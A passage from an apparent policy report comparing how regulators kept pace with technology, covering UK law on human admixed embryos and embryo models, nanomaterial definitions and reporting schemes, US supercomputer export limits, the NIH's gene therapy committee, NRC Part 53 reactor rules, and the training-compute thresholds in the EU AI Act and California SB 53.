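- cytoplasmic hybrids, or "cybrids", which scientists make by cloning with human cells and animal eggs, as the three licensed groups planned to do;
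- hybrids in the ordinary sense, from a human egg and animal sperm or the reverse;
- transgenic embryos, which are human embryos with animal DNA added to one or more cells;
- chimeras, which are human embryos with one or more animal cells added;
- any other embryo that contains both human and animal DNA, provided that the animal DNA is not predominant.

The first four depend on how a scientist makes the embryo. The last depends only on what the embryo contains, so the law would cover a new way of mixing the two species, whereas cloning had seemed to fall outside it in 2001. The last description does not cover an embryo that is mostly animal, though the word "predominant" leaves some room for argument. Ministers can amend the five descriptions, but not repeal them, if developments in science or medicine make that necessary or desirable and both Houses of Parliament agree. Anyone working with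 a human admixed embryo needs a licence, and nobody may keep the embryo past 14 days or the appearance of the primitive streak (an early sign that its cells are separating into different types), whichever comes first.

Parliament also corrected the original definition of an embryo, which is now "a live human embryo", with no mention of fertilisation. This is circular, as Jackson points out, but it relies on the word's ordinary meaning and fits the Lords' reasoning in 2003.

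### The money runs out

The new law came into force in October 2009. That month The Independent's *Vital embryo research driven out of Britain* reported that all three projects were over. Lyle Armstrong's group at Newcastle had created 278 embryos from human cells and cow eggs, but had no money to extract stem cells from them. The HFEA had extended the group's licence by three years in November 2008, but the extension brought no funding. Armstrong went to work in Spain. Stephen Minger of King's College left for industry, and Justin St John of Warwick took a job in Australia after his licence lapsed.

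The Medical Research Council (MRC) had turned down one of the three, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council had turned down another. The only reason Minger and Armstrong learned was that they had been competing with other projects.

The most likely reason is that a better method had appeared. Scientists had learned to turn adult skin cells into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPS cells), which behave much like embryonic ones, without an egg or an embryo. The news broke while the 2008 Act was still a bill. In a speech to the Lords on 19 November 2007, reprinted in *Key Speeches by David Alton* (Alton, 2010), Lord Alton cited weekend headlines that the stem cell revolution had ended the need for human embryos. The MRC raised its spending on stem cells from £23.6 million to £25.5 million, and PET reported that a larger share was going to iPS cells. Minger himself suspected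 that excitement about iPS cells had reduced reviewers' interest in cloning.

Minger also wondered whether reviewers with moral objections had marked the proposals down, but told Dolgin, in *No funding for hybrid cloning*, that he had no evidence of it. The head of the MRC replied that peer review ruled this out, though nobody could guarantee reviewers' private motives. Still, the heads of the funding councils had argued publicly against a ban, so their organisations probably did not set out to block the research. Ordinary scientific judgement is enough to explain the refusals, since Armstrong had embryos but no stem cells from them, while the rival method already worked and needed no eggs.

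Regulatory delay may have contributed. Fourteen months passed between the first applications and the first licences, and the breakthrough with human skin cells came near the end of that period. If the groups had received licences in early 2007, they might have had some results to show funders, but they might equally have spent the year finding out that the technique was difficult.

### Why the HFEA outlived the hybrids

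Unlike UKXIRA, the HFEA did not depend on a single technology, and the end of hybrid research meant only three fewer licences to oversee. Most of its work is with fertility clinics, and that work has kept growing. A minister told the Lords in June 2026 that IVF accounted for almost 21,000 babies in 2023, or one in 32 British births (Hansard, 2026). The HFEA therefore still had its inspectors, legal powers and links with scientists when the next kind of embryo research arrived. It was also established by statute. In 2006 the government planned to replace it with a joint authority for tissue and embryos, but that would have needed an act of Parliament, and ministers dropped the idea.

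Steady work has not kept the HFEA's remit up to date, though. It regulates licensed clinics, but some fertility companies now operate only online and arrange treatment at clinics they don't own. One of them, Apricity, closed and left patients stranded in the middle of treatment. They had to complain to trading standards officers because the HFEA's remit did not cover the closure of a digital service. The HFEA also cannot fine clinics. Lord Winston, the fertility specialist who had criticised the rules on pig research in 2007, said in the same debate that the HFEA had been important when the public was uneasy about embryos but was "no longer fit for purpose". He wanted IVF to come under ordinary medical regulation. Other speakers defended the HFEA, including a former chair, Baroness Deech, though she too wanted Parliament to modernise the Act.

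### Embryo models

The iPS cells that probably ended research on hybrids have since created a harder problem for the HFEA. Under the right conditions, stem cells can organise themselves into stem-cell-based embryo models, which resemble early embryos but require no egg, sperm or cloning. Jackson explains that these models appeal to researchers because a laboratory could make hundreds of thousands of them, while donated embryos are scarce. They may also let researchers watch gastrulation, when cells move into position to form organs, which happens mostly after the 14-day limit for real embryos.

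The drafters of the 2008 catch-all clause meant it to cover new ways of mixing species. It does not cover the models, which were the next challenge, because they contain only human DNA.

It is uncertain whether a court would stretch the word "embryo" again, this time to cover models. Jackson doubts it, because in 2003 everyone accepted that a cloned embryo was an embryo, whereas most scientists do not think a model is one. But some researchers expect that experts will eventually be unable to tell the best models from embryos. A judge could then reason, as Lord Steyn did, that protection should not depend on how an embryo came about. The HFEA said in 2024 that models "are not human embryos in the current law". For now, researchers may make them without a licence and grow them for as long as they like.

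The HFEA added that the law does not allow the models to be used in treating patients. Jackson disagrees, writing that placing a model in a woman would be unethical but not illegal. The disagreement is worrying because almost everyone would want to prohibit this use.

Since 2008, ministers have had the power to extend the legal definition of "embryo" without a new statute, if scientific developments make this necessary or desirable. No minister had used this power when Jackson wrote. Using it for embryo models would bring them under the full set of rules for embryos, because the Act does not let the HFEA apply lighter rules to some types. Every group in the field would have to stop work and wait for a licence.

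Something similar happened in Australia, where the legal definition of an embryo covers anything that could develop as far as the primitive streak, however it was created. In June 2020 the licensing committee halted work on one type of model and then decided that it was legally an embryo. *Three-Dimensional Models of Implantation Using Human Stem Cells* reports that the committee issued its first licence in October 2022, for up to 117,010 models, after a delay of 28 months. The Australian wording avoids Britain's old mistake of naming a method, but it depends on a model's potential, which is very hard to establish. Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*, argues that uncertainty about this potential is unavoidable. The decisive test would be to try to start a pregnancy, which no one could ethically do.

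Britain has so far relied on voluntary rules for embryo models. In July 2024 Cambridge Reproduction, a university research centre, and PET published a code of practice, which its authors said would need regular review because the science was moving fast. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics supports the code as a first step but wants Parliament to go further. It recommends that the Act treat models and embryos as legally distinct and prohibit placing a model in a person or an animal for reproduction. It also proposes a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of lighter rules. *Next steps for the regulation of stem cell-based embryo models* (Cave, 2025) reports that a health minister, regulators, funders and scientists met to discuss the plan and agreed that a tailored approach was needed.

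The categories that such rules might use are already changing. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research distinguished "integrated" models, which contain all the main parts of an early embryo, from "non-integrated" ones. According to *Beyond integration*, the society dropped these terms in its 2025 guidelines. A British act that adopted them in 2022 would have been out of date in three years. In September 2026, Starr's *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* introduced an ethical framework by Naomi Moris and colleagues that starts from the features of a model that matter morally.

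The government has been slower. In 2023 the HFEA asked for changes to the Act, including ways to accommodate new science. In July 2025 a minister admitted that officials had made no formal assessment of how to regulate embryo models (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). In June 2026 the minister replying to the Lords debate said there would be no reform in the current session of Parliament.

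The 14-day limit has started to matter. In 1990, no laboratory could keep an embryo alive that long. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended raising the limit to 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a limit for each project, and the HFEA would enforce that limit as a condition of the licence. Ministers can tighten the 14-day limit by regulation, but raising it would probably take an act of Parliament.

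## What became of the bodies and definitions created for nanotechnology?

European governments and the United States mostly left nanotechnology to the agencies that already regulated chemicals, food and medicines, whereas Britain gave embryo research a single regulator with its own statute. Nanotechnology means making and using structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick.

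### From tiny machines to fine powders

In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that people might one day build machines on the scale of atoms. Many accounts trace nanotechnology to this talk, although Feynman did not use the word, as *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) notes. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined such machines copying themselves and warned that they might spread out of control. This fear, nicknamed "grey goo", reached American law in 2003, when Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act. The act ordered a study of responsible development that was to consider self-replicating machines and their release into the environment.

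The products that arrived were much less dramatic. *Defra launches nano initiative*, The Engineer's article on the 2006 launch of a British reporting scheme, listed sunscreens, paints, diesel additives and clothing. In evidence printed in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Nanotechnologies and Food* (2010), the Food Standards Agency (FSA) described others, including silver particles that kill bacteria and carbon nanotubes that strengthen tennis racquets.

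The risks were different too. Very fine particles of a substance can behave differently in the body or in a river than larger grains do. To judge that risk, regulators needed toxicity tests and exposure data, which rules written for self-replicating machines would not have produced.

### The American initiative

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative began in 2001, and the 2003 act gave it a legal basis. It coordinates research across 20 federal departments, agencies and commissions, which each fund their own work. It does not regulate anyone. A committee of the participating agencies governs it, and the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office provides technical and administrative support, according to the National Academies' 2025 review.

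Both the initiative and the office were still operating under the 2003 act in April 2026, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026). Their work has changed as the science has. The supplement describes nanotechnology as a foundation for semiconductors, quantum computing and AI hardware, and the coordination office now also staffs the federal group on microelectronics. This change was easy because the initiative defines its field by size alone and imposes no duties on companies.

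### Asking companies to volunteer

Regulators had little idea which nanomaterials companies were making. In September 2006 Britain's environment department, Defra, invited companies and researchers to report their nanomaterials voluntarily over the next two years. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) reports that Defra had received nine submissions by May 2008, seven from industry and two from universities, with none in the latest quarter. By the end of that year the total was eleven. A Defra official told the Lords committee in March 2009 that the scheme had "not been terribly successful", and pointed to companies' desire to keep new developments confidential.

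The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opened a similar scheme in January 2008 and contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations to promote it. For the basic part of the scheme, the EPA asked companies for information they already had, and for the in-depth part it asked them to help produce new test data. By 8 December 2008, 29 companies and associations had reported 123 materials, but only four companies had joined the in-depth part, according to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009).

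The EPA compared these reports with two public databases and estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. This figure is rough, because one database does not separate research samples from commercial products, and the other relies on manufacturers' advertising. But when the EPA counted chemicals instead of individual materials, nearly two-thirds were still missing from the reports.

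The EPA called the scheme a success because it had learned a good deal about what companies made and how they handled it. But very few submissions included toxicity studies, and the EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials". The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund said the scheme had failed to provide the data needed to judge safety.

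Companies have little reason to report voluntarily, because reporting may help their competitors or attract regulation and they lose nothing by staying silent. Those with reassuring results have more reason to come forward, so a regulator cannot assume that the unreported materials resemble the reported ones. The Royal Society's *S&T Committee (Lords): Nanotechnologies and food* recommended that Defra look at compulsory reporting. The EPA made reporting compulsory in 2017, nine years after it first asked companies to report voluntarily, and France set up a national register.

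### Half the particles

A law that requires extra tests for nanomaterials has to define them. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2011) offered a single definition for use across EU law. A material counts if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Particles stuck together in clumps still count individually.

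The size limit is a proxy, like a compute threshold for AI models. Regulators want to know whether the particles behave unusually, but a size is easier to agree on. The Commission deliberately left danger out of the definition, which is meant to identify materials that may need closer testing.

Neither the 100-nanometre limit nor the 50% threshold has a firm scientific basis. The Commission's scientific advisers said that the 100-nanometre limit was based on general consensus, and that there was no scientific evidence it was the right one. For the share of particles, they suggested a statistical approach with a threshold of 0.15%. The Commission thought this would cover too many common materials, and chose 50% on the principle that a material should take its name from what it mostly consists of. The 2011 text let lawmakers lower the threshold to as little as 1% if they had concerns about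 health, safety, the environment or competitiveness. No EU law ever did so, according to the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022).

### One powder, two answers

Whether a rule counts particles or weighs them greatly affects which materials it covers. Suppose a powder contains 1,000 round particles of one substance, of which 900 are 50 nanometres across and 100 are 1,000 nanometres across. Under a rule that counts particles, the powder is a nanomaterial because 90% of its particles are in the range.

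The mass of a round particle grows with the cube of its diameter. Each large particle therefore weighs (1,000 ÷ 50)³ = 8,000 times as much as a small one. The small particles' share of the total mass is:

900 ÷ (900 + 100 × 8,000) = 900 ÷ 800,900 ≈ 0.11%

A rule that required half the mass to be in the range would exclude this powder. The EPA's 2017 reporting rule would also exclude it, since that rule exempts materials in which particles in the range make up less than 1% of the weight.

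Counting particles suits the purpose better than weighing them. The Commission notes that a single particle one millimetre across weighs as much as a trillion particles of 100 nanometres. Under a mass rule, a few coarse grains could exempt a very fine powder from the law.

But counting is harder. Many common instruments measure all the particles together, and the large ones dominate the signal. Engineers can convert the result into a count, but this is reliable only if the particles have similar shapes and sizes. In the example, suppose a laboratory measures the small particles as 0.012% of the mass when they are actually 0.112%. This error of a tenth of a percentage point lowers their calculated share by number from 90% to just under 50%, so the powder is no longer classified as a nanomaterial.

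An electron microscope avoids the conversion, but not every laboratory has one, and its users still have to decide where one particle in a clump ends and the next begins. The Commission acknowledges in its review that different methods, or even different ways of taking a sample, can give opposite results for a material close to the threshold. The EU paid for a research project to improve the methods. In 2025 the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), was still issuing reference materials to make the tests more reliable.

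### A late review

The 2011 recommendation set a December 2014 deadline for reviewing the definition, particularly its 50% threshold. The Commission began the review on time and published three technical reports in 2014 and 2015, but did not hold its final consultation until 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) revised the definition seven and a half years after the deadline.

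The Commission kept the threshold at 50% and removed the option to lower it. The new text covers only solid particles, and it replaces a short list of carbon materials with a general rule for very thin fibres and plates. It also reduces the amount of counting by automatically excluding materials with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, since fine powders have a lot of surface for their volume.

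The powder in the example has about 6.1, so it still qualifies. If its large particles were 1,100 nanometres across instead of 1,000, the figure would drop to about 5.6, and the shortcut would exclude the powder even though 90% of its particles were still in the range. Two proxies for the same thing can therefore disagree. This may never happen in practice, since the Commission relies on tests of many commercial materials, which found no conflict of this kind.

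The delay also held up other laws. EU officials responsible for food and cosmetics had started to align their definitions with the 2011 one, but stopped when the review began to wait for the result. A late review under an AI law could hold up other laws in the same way.

The revised definition did not automatically change EU law, because a Commission recommendation is not binding. EU laws on chemicals, biocides and medical devices had copied the main parts of the 2011 wording, and the Joint Research Centre noted in 2025 that the main chemicals law, REACH, still used the old definition. The Commission now advises lawmakers to refer to its latest definition instead of copying the text. It also recommends keeping the definition unchanged for at least five years, so that other laws have time to adopt it.

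### Absorption into ordinary law

The FSA told the Lords committee in 2009 that it had found no major gaps in food law. Businesses already had a duty not to sell unsafe food, and a recent amendment required a new safety assessment when a company used nanotechnology to make an existing additive.

At the time, the FSA knew of only two such foods on sale in Britain, both supplements. One contained tiny silver particles. Its maker had not supplied enough safety data, so the FSA expected it to lose its permission in 2010 under general rules on supplements. The other contained co-enzyme Q10 in micelles, droplets about 30 nanometres across. The German authorities decided it did not need approval as a novel food, because the small size had not significantly changed its properties.

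Neither supplement would clearly count as a nanomaterial under the Commission's 2022 definition. The silver particles averaged 0.8 nanometres, below the lower limit, and micelles are not solid. Officials could deal with both products because the criteria in food law concerned safety data and changed properties. But the Earl of Selborne, a committee member, questioned why the silver supplement should stay on sale in the meantime.

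Nanotechnology was easier to fit into existing regulation for medicines, because a regulator examines each new drug before anyone can sell it. In the United States, under guidance issued in 2014, the FDA considers both the 100-nanometre limit and whether a company has designed a product to have properties that depend on its size, up to 1,000 nanometres. The FDA's annual spending on nanotechnology has risen from just under $8 million to between $11 million and $12 million, as more medical products using it come up for review.

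Chemicals caused more trouble because American law identifies a substance by its molecules, regardless of particle size. The EPA treated carbon nanotubes as new chemicals, so companies had to notify it before making them. Between 2005 and the end of 2008 it reviewed more than fifty notices for new nanoscale chemicals, and where necessary it required protective equipment, safety tests or limits on use. But a very fine version of a chemical already on the EPA's list did not count as new, because it has the same molecules as the ordinary version. The voluntary scheme was partly meant to gather information about these materials. In 2018 the EU amended REACH, its chemicals regulation, to require specific information about nanoscale forms, and companies have had to comply since January 2020.

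### Did nanotechnology need its own regime?

The case against a special regime for nanotechnology is fairly strong. A regulator set up to control self-replicating machines would have had nothing to regulate. One set up for everything at the nanoscale would have had to understand products as different as tennis racquets and low-fat mayonnaise. In the Commission's 2021 consultation, 66% of the 137 respondents agreed that nanomaterials did not need separate legislation, although some sectors might need specific provisions. About a quarter thought a separate law might work better. More than half of the respondents came from industry, so the results are not a guide to public opinion.

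Critics of absorption reply that it left gaps. The French safety agency ANSES (2023) considers the EU's 2022 definition too restrictive and thinks it could weaken health and environmental protection. The data are also a problem. Britain's toxicology advisers concluded in 2005 that standard tests should detect nanomaterials' hazards, but that they did not know enough to rule out effects the tests would miss. Andrew Wadge of the FSA, who defended the legal framework before the Lords committee, agreed that testing was the real difficulty.

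Both sides have a point, because a regulator can have legal authority over a product without knowing whether it is safe. Absorption worked best where companies had to provide safety data before selling a product, as with medicines and food additives. It worked worst for existing chemicals, where the regulator had to find the data itself.

Public research can fill some of that gap, but it is vulnerable to budget cuts. In the 2026 budget, the president requested $1.45 billion for the American initiative, 36% less than the $2.25 billion spent in 2024. The request for "responsible development", the category that includes research on health and environmental risks, fell by 71%, from $53.9 million to $15.5 million. The budget included no nanotechnology money for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers and had spent $10.5 million in 2024. Congress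 decides the final amounts. If it agreed to the cuts, the initiative and its coordination office would continue, but much of the safety research that other regulators rely on would end.

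## Which regulators have changed along with their technology, and how?

The European Commission took almost eleven years to revise a non-binding definition of nanomaterials. Three American agencies have revised binding rules. The Commerce Department licenses exports of powerful computers, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set the conditions for early genetic engineering, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Each agency started from an assumption about the technology that later stopped being true. Some of their revisions took effect at once, while others took years.

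### A speed limit for computers

Fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines, so the United States restricts their export. In the early 1990s there were few of these machines, and American companies made nearly all of them. The Commerce Department rated each one in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set limit. MTOPS measures speed, whereas AI compute thresholds count the total operations used to train a model.

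The rating was theoretical because it came from a computer's design rather than from timing the computer on a real task. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate (cycles per second) and left out how quickly the memory supplied data and how the processors were connected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, noted that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two.

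From 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters could sell freely to tier 1 and almost nothing to tier 4, so most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, India and Russia. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, list the successive limits:

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Foreign buyers generally |
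| 1994 | 1,500 | Foreign buyers generally |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (6,500 for military buyers) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | All buyers in tier 3 |

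Between January 1996 and January 2002, the limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose 27-fold, doubling about every 15 months, as the government tried to keep up with ordinary chips. In 2004 most new desktop computers were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a licence under the 1996 limit.

Linked computers were a bigger problem, because the limit applied to each machine separately and anyone with enough ordinary computers could connect them into a cluster that worked as one. By May 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit of 28,000 that the government set in August 2000. A congressional committee had found that buyers in China were linking smaller machines in this way. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to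 build, so the limit may still have slowed some users down.

### Six months' notice

Congress made part of the system slower to change. In November 1997 it required exporters to tell the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The president could raise this threshold, but had to justify the increase to Congress and then wait six months.

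The technology advanced faster than the notification level could be raised. A level of 6,500 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) came into force on 1 February 2000, and the administration announced the same day that it wanted 12,500. That level came into force on 14 August, and about two weeks later the administration told Congress that it wanted 28,000. That October, Congress shortened the waiting period for new levels to 60 days.

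The president chose 28,000 because the industry expected machines with eight processors, rated at 26,000 MTOPS, to be widely available early in 2001. That left a margin of only 7.7% above ordinary machines. If their speed doubled every 15 months, as the limits had, they would use up the margin in:

15 × log₂(28,000 ÷ 26,000) ≈ 1.6 months

On this estimate, ordinary machines would have overtaken the August 2000 limit by about the spring of 2001. The new notification level was not due to start until February 2001, so most of its useful life would have passed before it took effect. In January 2001 the administration raised the licensing limit again, to 85,000.

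These increases reflected market availability more than danger. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and computers that fast remained just as useful for designing fighters after they went on sale in shops. The administration argued that controlling chips available worldwide was impossible, but the law also required the president to consider every potential military use of the faster machines. GAO found that the August 2000 justification covered only 22 of 172 known uses and did not explain how any of them would affect American security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) still called for a more thorough analysis when the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS.

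### Replacing the measure

The government found it much easier to raise the limit than to replace MTOPS. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had concluded at the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By 2001 GAO, a Pentagon advisory board and a Washington think tank had all called for abandoning it. In January 2001 President Clinton said the controls lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because the 1997 law required them. In 2003 the House of Representatives narrowly voted against repealing those requirements. Some people defended MTOPS, arguing that an imperfect measure was better than none and that everyone at least knew how to apply it.

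Officials had also struggled to find a better measure. Since 1999 they had considered counting processors and measuring the speed of memory and connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, reported in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that every alternative was hard to define or needed more of the manufacturers' confidential data.

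In 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments tested how computers performed on the work the government needed. They found that the old formula counted simple operations that cheap chips performed for sound and video, which could double a machine's apparent scientific power. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only high-precision arithmetic. It then multiplies the result by 0.9 for vector processors, the specialised kind in many top supercomputers, and by 0.3 for other processors.

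Suppose two computers, one with vector processors and one with ordinary processors, can each perform one trillion high-precision operations a second. The vector machine scores 0.9 and the ordinary one scores 0.3. The 2006 limit was 0.75, so only the vector machine would have needed a licence for export to a tier 3 country. An ordinary machine would have had to reach 2.5 trillion operations a second before the limit applied.

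The new measure did not solve the problem of clusters. Some Chinese clusters were already among the fastest computers in the world, so the bureau set the limit to focus on specialised machines that the government could still control. The bureau was attempting less than before, which was probably realistic.

The president reported the change to Congress on 3 February 2006, and most of it took effect 80 days later, more than ten years after the study that had criticised MTOPS. While drafting the rule, officials noticed that another section of the regulations contained a limit of 500 MTOPS, which they had repeatedly overlooked when raising the main limit. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government raised the new measure's limit in 2016, again after reporting to Congress under the 1997 law.

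### The committee for recombinant DNA

The NIH created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in the mid-1970s, when biologists had just learned to join DNA from different organisms. Nobody knew whether a bacterium carrying a gene from, say, a tumour virus could escape and cause disease, so the NIH's first guidelines, issued in 1976, treated the technique itself as a possible danger. They sorted experiments by likely hazard and required precautions ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms with filtered air.

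Researchers found early on that the laboratory strain of bacteria most of them used survived poorly in the human gut, and the feared outbreaks did not happen. From 1978 the NIH moved whole classes of experiment to lower levels of precaution or exempted them, while keeping stricter rules for work with dangerous germs. The NIH could do this without a new statute because the guidelines were a condition of its funding.

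The RAC later took on gene therapy, which the guidelines call human gene transfer. Researchers sent the NIH their plans for each trial, and the committee discussed some of these plans in public. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial. Young writes that the RAC then received stronger oversight powers to protect research participants.

The NIH later withdrew this review in two steps. First, following advice from the Institute of Medicine, it changed the criteria for choosing which trials the committee would examine in depth, only five months after proposing the change (NIH, 2016). In August 2018 it proposed ending the committee's review of individual trials altogether, and it made this final eight months later (NIH, 2019). It also said it would no longer register new trials or accept safety reports on those already registered (NIH, 2019).

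The main reason was duplication, since the FDA already had to authorise each trial. The NIH developed the proposal with the FDA, which continued to regulate the trials. But the RAC had debated trials in public, whereas the FDA keeps much of what companies submit confidential. The NIH also closed a national database of gene transfer studies, leaving a gap like the missing register of xenotransplant patients.

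The NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and widened its subject. The NIH described this as a return towards the committee's original purpose as an open forum on the science, safety and ethics of emerging biotechnologies. NExTRAC reported in 2021 on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, and in 2023 on research with personal health data.

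NExTRAC had a wide remit, but the health department still terminated it in 2025. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, lists it among 75 advisory committees terminated that year and gives cost-cutting as the reason in its case. The charter put the committee's total cost, including staff, at about $421,000 a year. NIH re-established the committee that September and called a meeting to finish a report on involving the public in clinical research (*Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations*, 2025). The members learned that this meeting would be their last, according to a news report that the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted in part. The new charter runs until September 2027, so the committee may still exist on paper.

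The NIH could redesign the committee without needing Congress to act, and the government could close it just as easily. The British government had the same freedom with UKXIRA. NExTRAC was also less necessary than the RAC had been, because it advised on subjects the NIH referred to it and no researcher had to wait for its opinion before starting work.

### Reactors without water

Nearly all American nuclear power plants are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. As Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains, a company could apply to the NRC for a licence in two steps under a set of rules called Part 50, or in one step under Part 52. Both sets were designed mostly for large light-water reactors, but many companies now want to build reactors cooled by helium, molten salt or liquid sodium.

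The old rules did not ban these designs, but an applicant had to show that each requirement was met, did not apply or deserved an exemption. For example, many of the requirements deal with the danger of a pipe breaking and cooling water escaping. A helium-cooled reactor has no cooling water to lose, so its designer would have to explain what else keeps the fuel from overheating, and the NRC's staff would have to judge the explanation.

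Even some water-cooled plants needed exemptions to use newer alloys in their fuel tubes, because the NRC's rule on emergency cooling named particular zirconium alloys. Exemptions make the regulator examine each departure from the rules, which is useful while a design is unfamiliar. But they take time, and applicants cannot be sure in advance what they will have to prove.

In 2019 Congress ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to write rules for any type of reactor by the end of 2027. The commission approved the rules, called Part 53, on 25 March 2026. This was more than a year ahead of the deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026), but about seven years after the order. The rules took effect on 29 April 2026 (NRC, 2026).

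The NRC calls Part 53 risk-informed, performance-based and technology-inclusive. "Risk-informed" means that an applicant estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do, then concentrates on the ones that matter most. "Performance-based" means that a rule sets a result, such as a maximum radiation dose for people nearby, and lets the designer decide how to achieve it. According to the NRC, Part 53 also adjusts security requirements to the risk and lets developers complete licensing in stages. Part 53 is voluntary, so companies can still use the older rules.

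Rules of this kind will probably survive new designs better than a list of required equipment, but they are harder to check. An inspector can count pumps, but estimating accident risk requires data, and a reactor that nobody has operated has produced very little. Another rule partly addresses this problem. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that applicants may now use evidence from demonstration reactors run by the Department of Energy or the military. They must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC still makes its own assessment. The NRC proposed this rule in April 2026 and completed it in October, after receiving 136 comments.

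That rule amended Part 53 only about six months after it took effect, and more changes are likely. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to speed up licensing and carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). A further proposal runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). Frequent changes may keep the rules up to date with the technology, but they also make it harder for a company to design a reactor that will take years to build.

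In 2026 the NRC issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, and the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years (NRC, 2026). Reviews usually take a year or more, so the companies had probably applied under the older rules. If so, the mismatch between those rules and the new designs was expensive and inconvenient but did not stop construction.

### What made revision possible

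A broad mission helped the NRC and the Commerce Department. The NRC was responsible for the safety of civilian reactors whatever their coolant, so a helium-cooled reactor never fell outside its remit. By contrast, a cloned embryo had seemed to fall outside the HFEA's. The Commerce Department had to keep militarily useful technology from certain countries, and it could change its measure of computer speed without changing that aim. The RAC had a narrower subject and got new work only because the NIH widened its remit.

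Expert staff mattered too, although the officials who changed the rules did not always follow their advice. The American government was a major user of supercomputers, and its weapons laboratories understood clusters well. In February 2000 one of them, Lawrence Livermore, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". The administration still did not account for clusters when it set the new limit that August. By 2004 the Defense and Energy Departments were directly involved in designing the new measure, which fitted the technology better.

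The power to amend rules without new legislation explains much of the difference in speed. The president could raise the licensing limit for computers immediately, and the NIH ended its review of gene therapy trials in eight months. The Federal Communications Commission lacked this power over the definition of an autodialer, so it could not update the definition. But regulators also need a reason to use the power. The NRC already had general authority to write reactor rules before 2019, but it produced Part 53 only after Congress ordered it to.

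Applicants often supply the reason for changing the rules. Computer makers were losing sales, researchers were reporting to two agencies, and reactor developers faced rules written for a different machine. All of them could point to rules that covered too much or did not fit, and most of the resulting changes reduced their burden. Exporters had little reason to ask the government to close the gap in the rules for computer clusters, and the government never closed it. Oversight of gene therapy, the clearest case of tightening, became stronger after a death.

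These three cases were selected because their rules changed, so they cannot show how often revision succeeds or whether the conditions they share caused it. The committee in one of them has since lost its role. UKXIRA met some of the same conditions but had almost no applicants and closed. A fairer test would start with all the bodies that governments created for new technologies over a given period, including those that no longer exist, and count how many met the same conditions but failed to adapt.

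## Does training compute still identify the AI models that laws are meant to cover?

The American limit on computer exports became outdated because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. AI laws that rely on training compute now have the opposite problem, because developers can build very capable models that stay below the threshold. Training compute still separates the few companies that can afford the largest training runs from everyone else, but it is a much poorer guide to which of those companies' models the law should cover.

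### The lines in current law

| Law | Line (FLOP) | When it applies | Main duties above the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Since January 2026 | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents; companies with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
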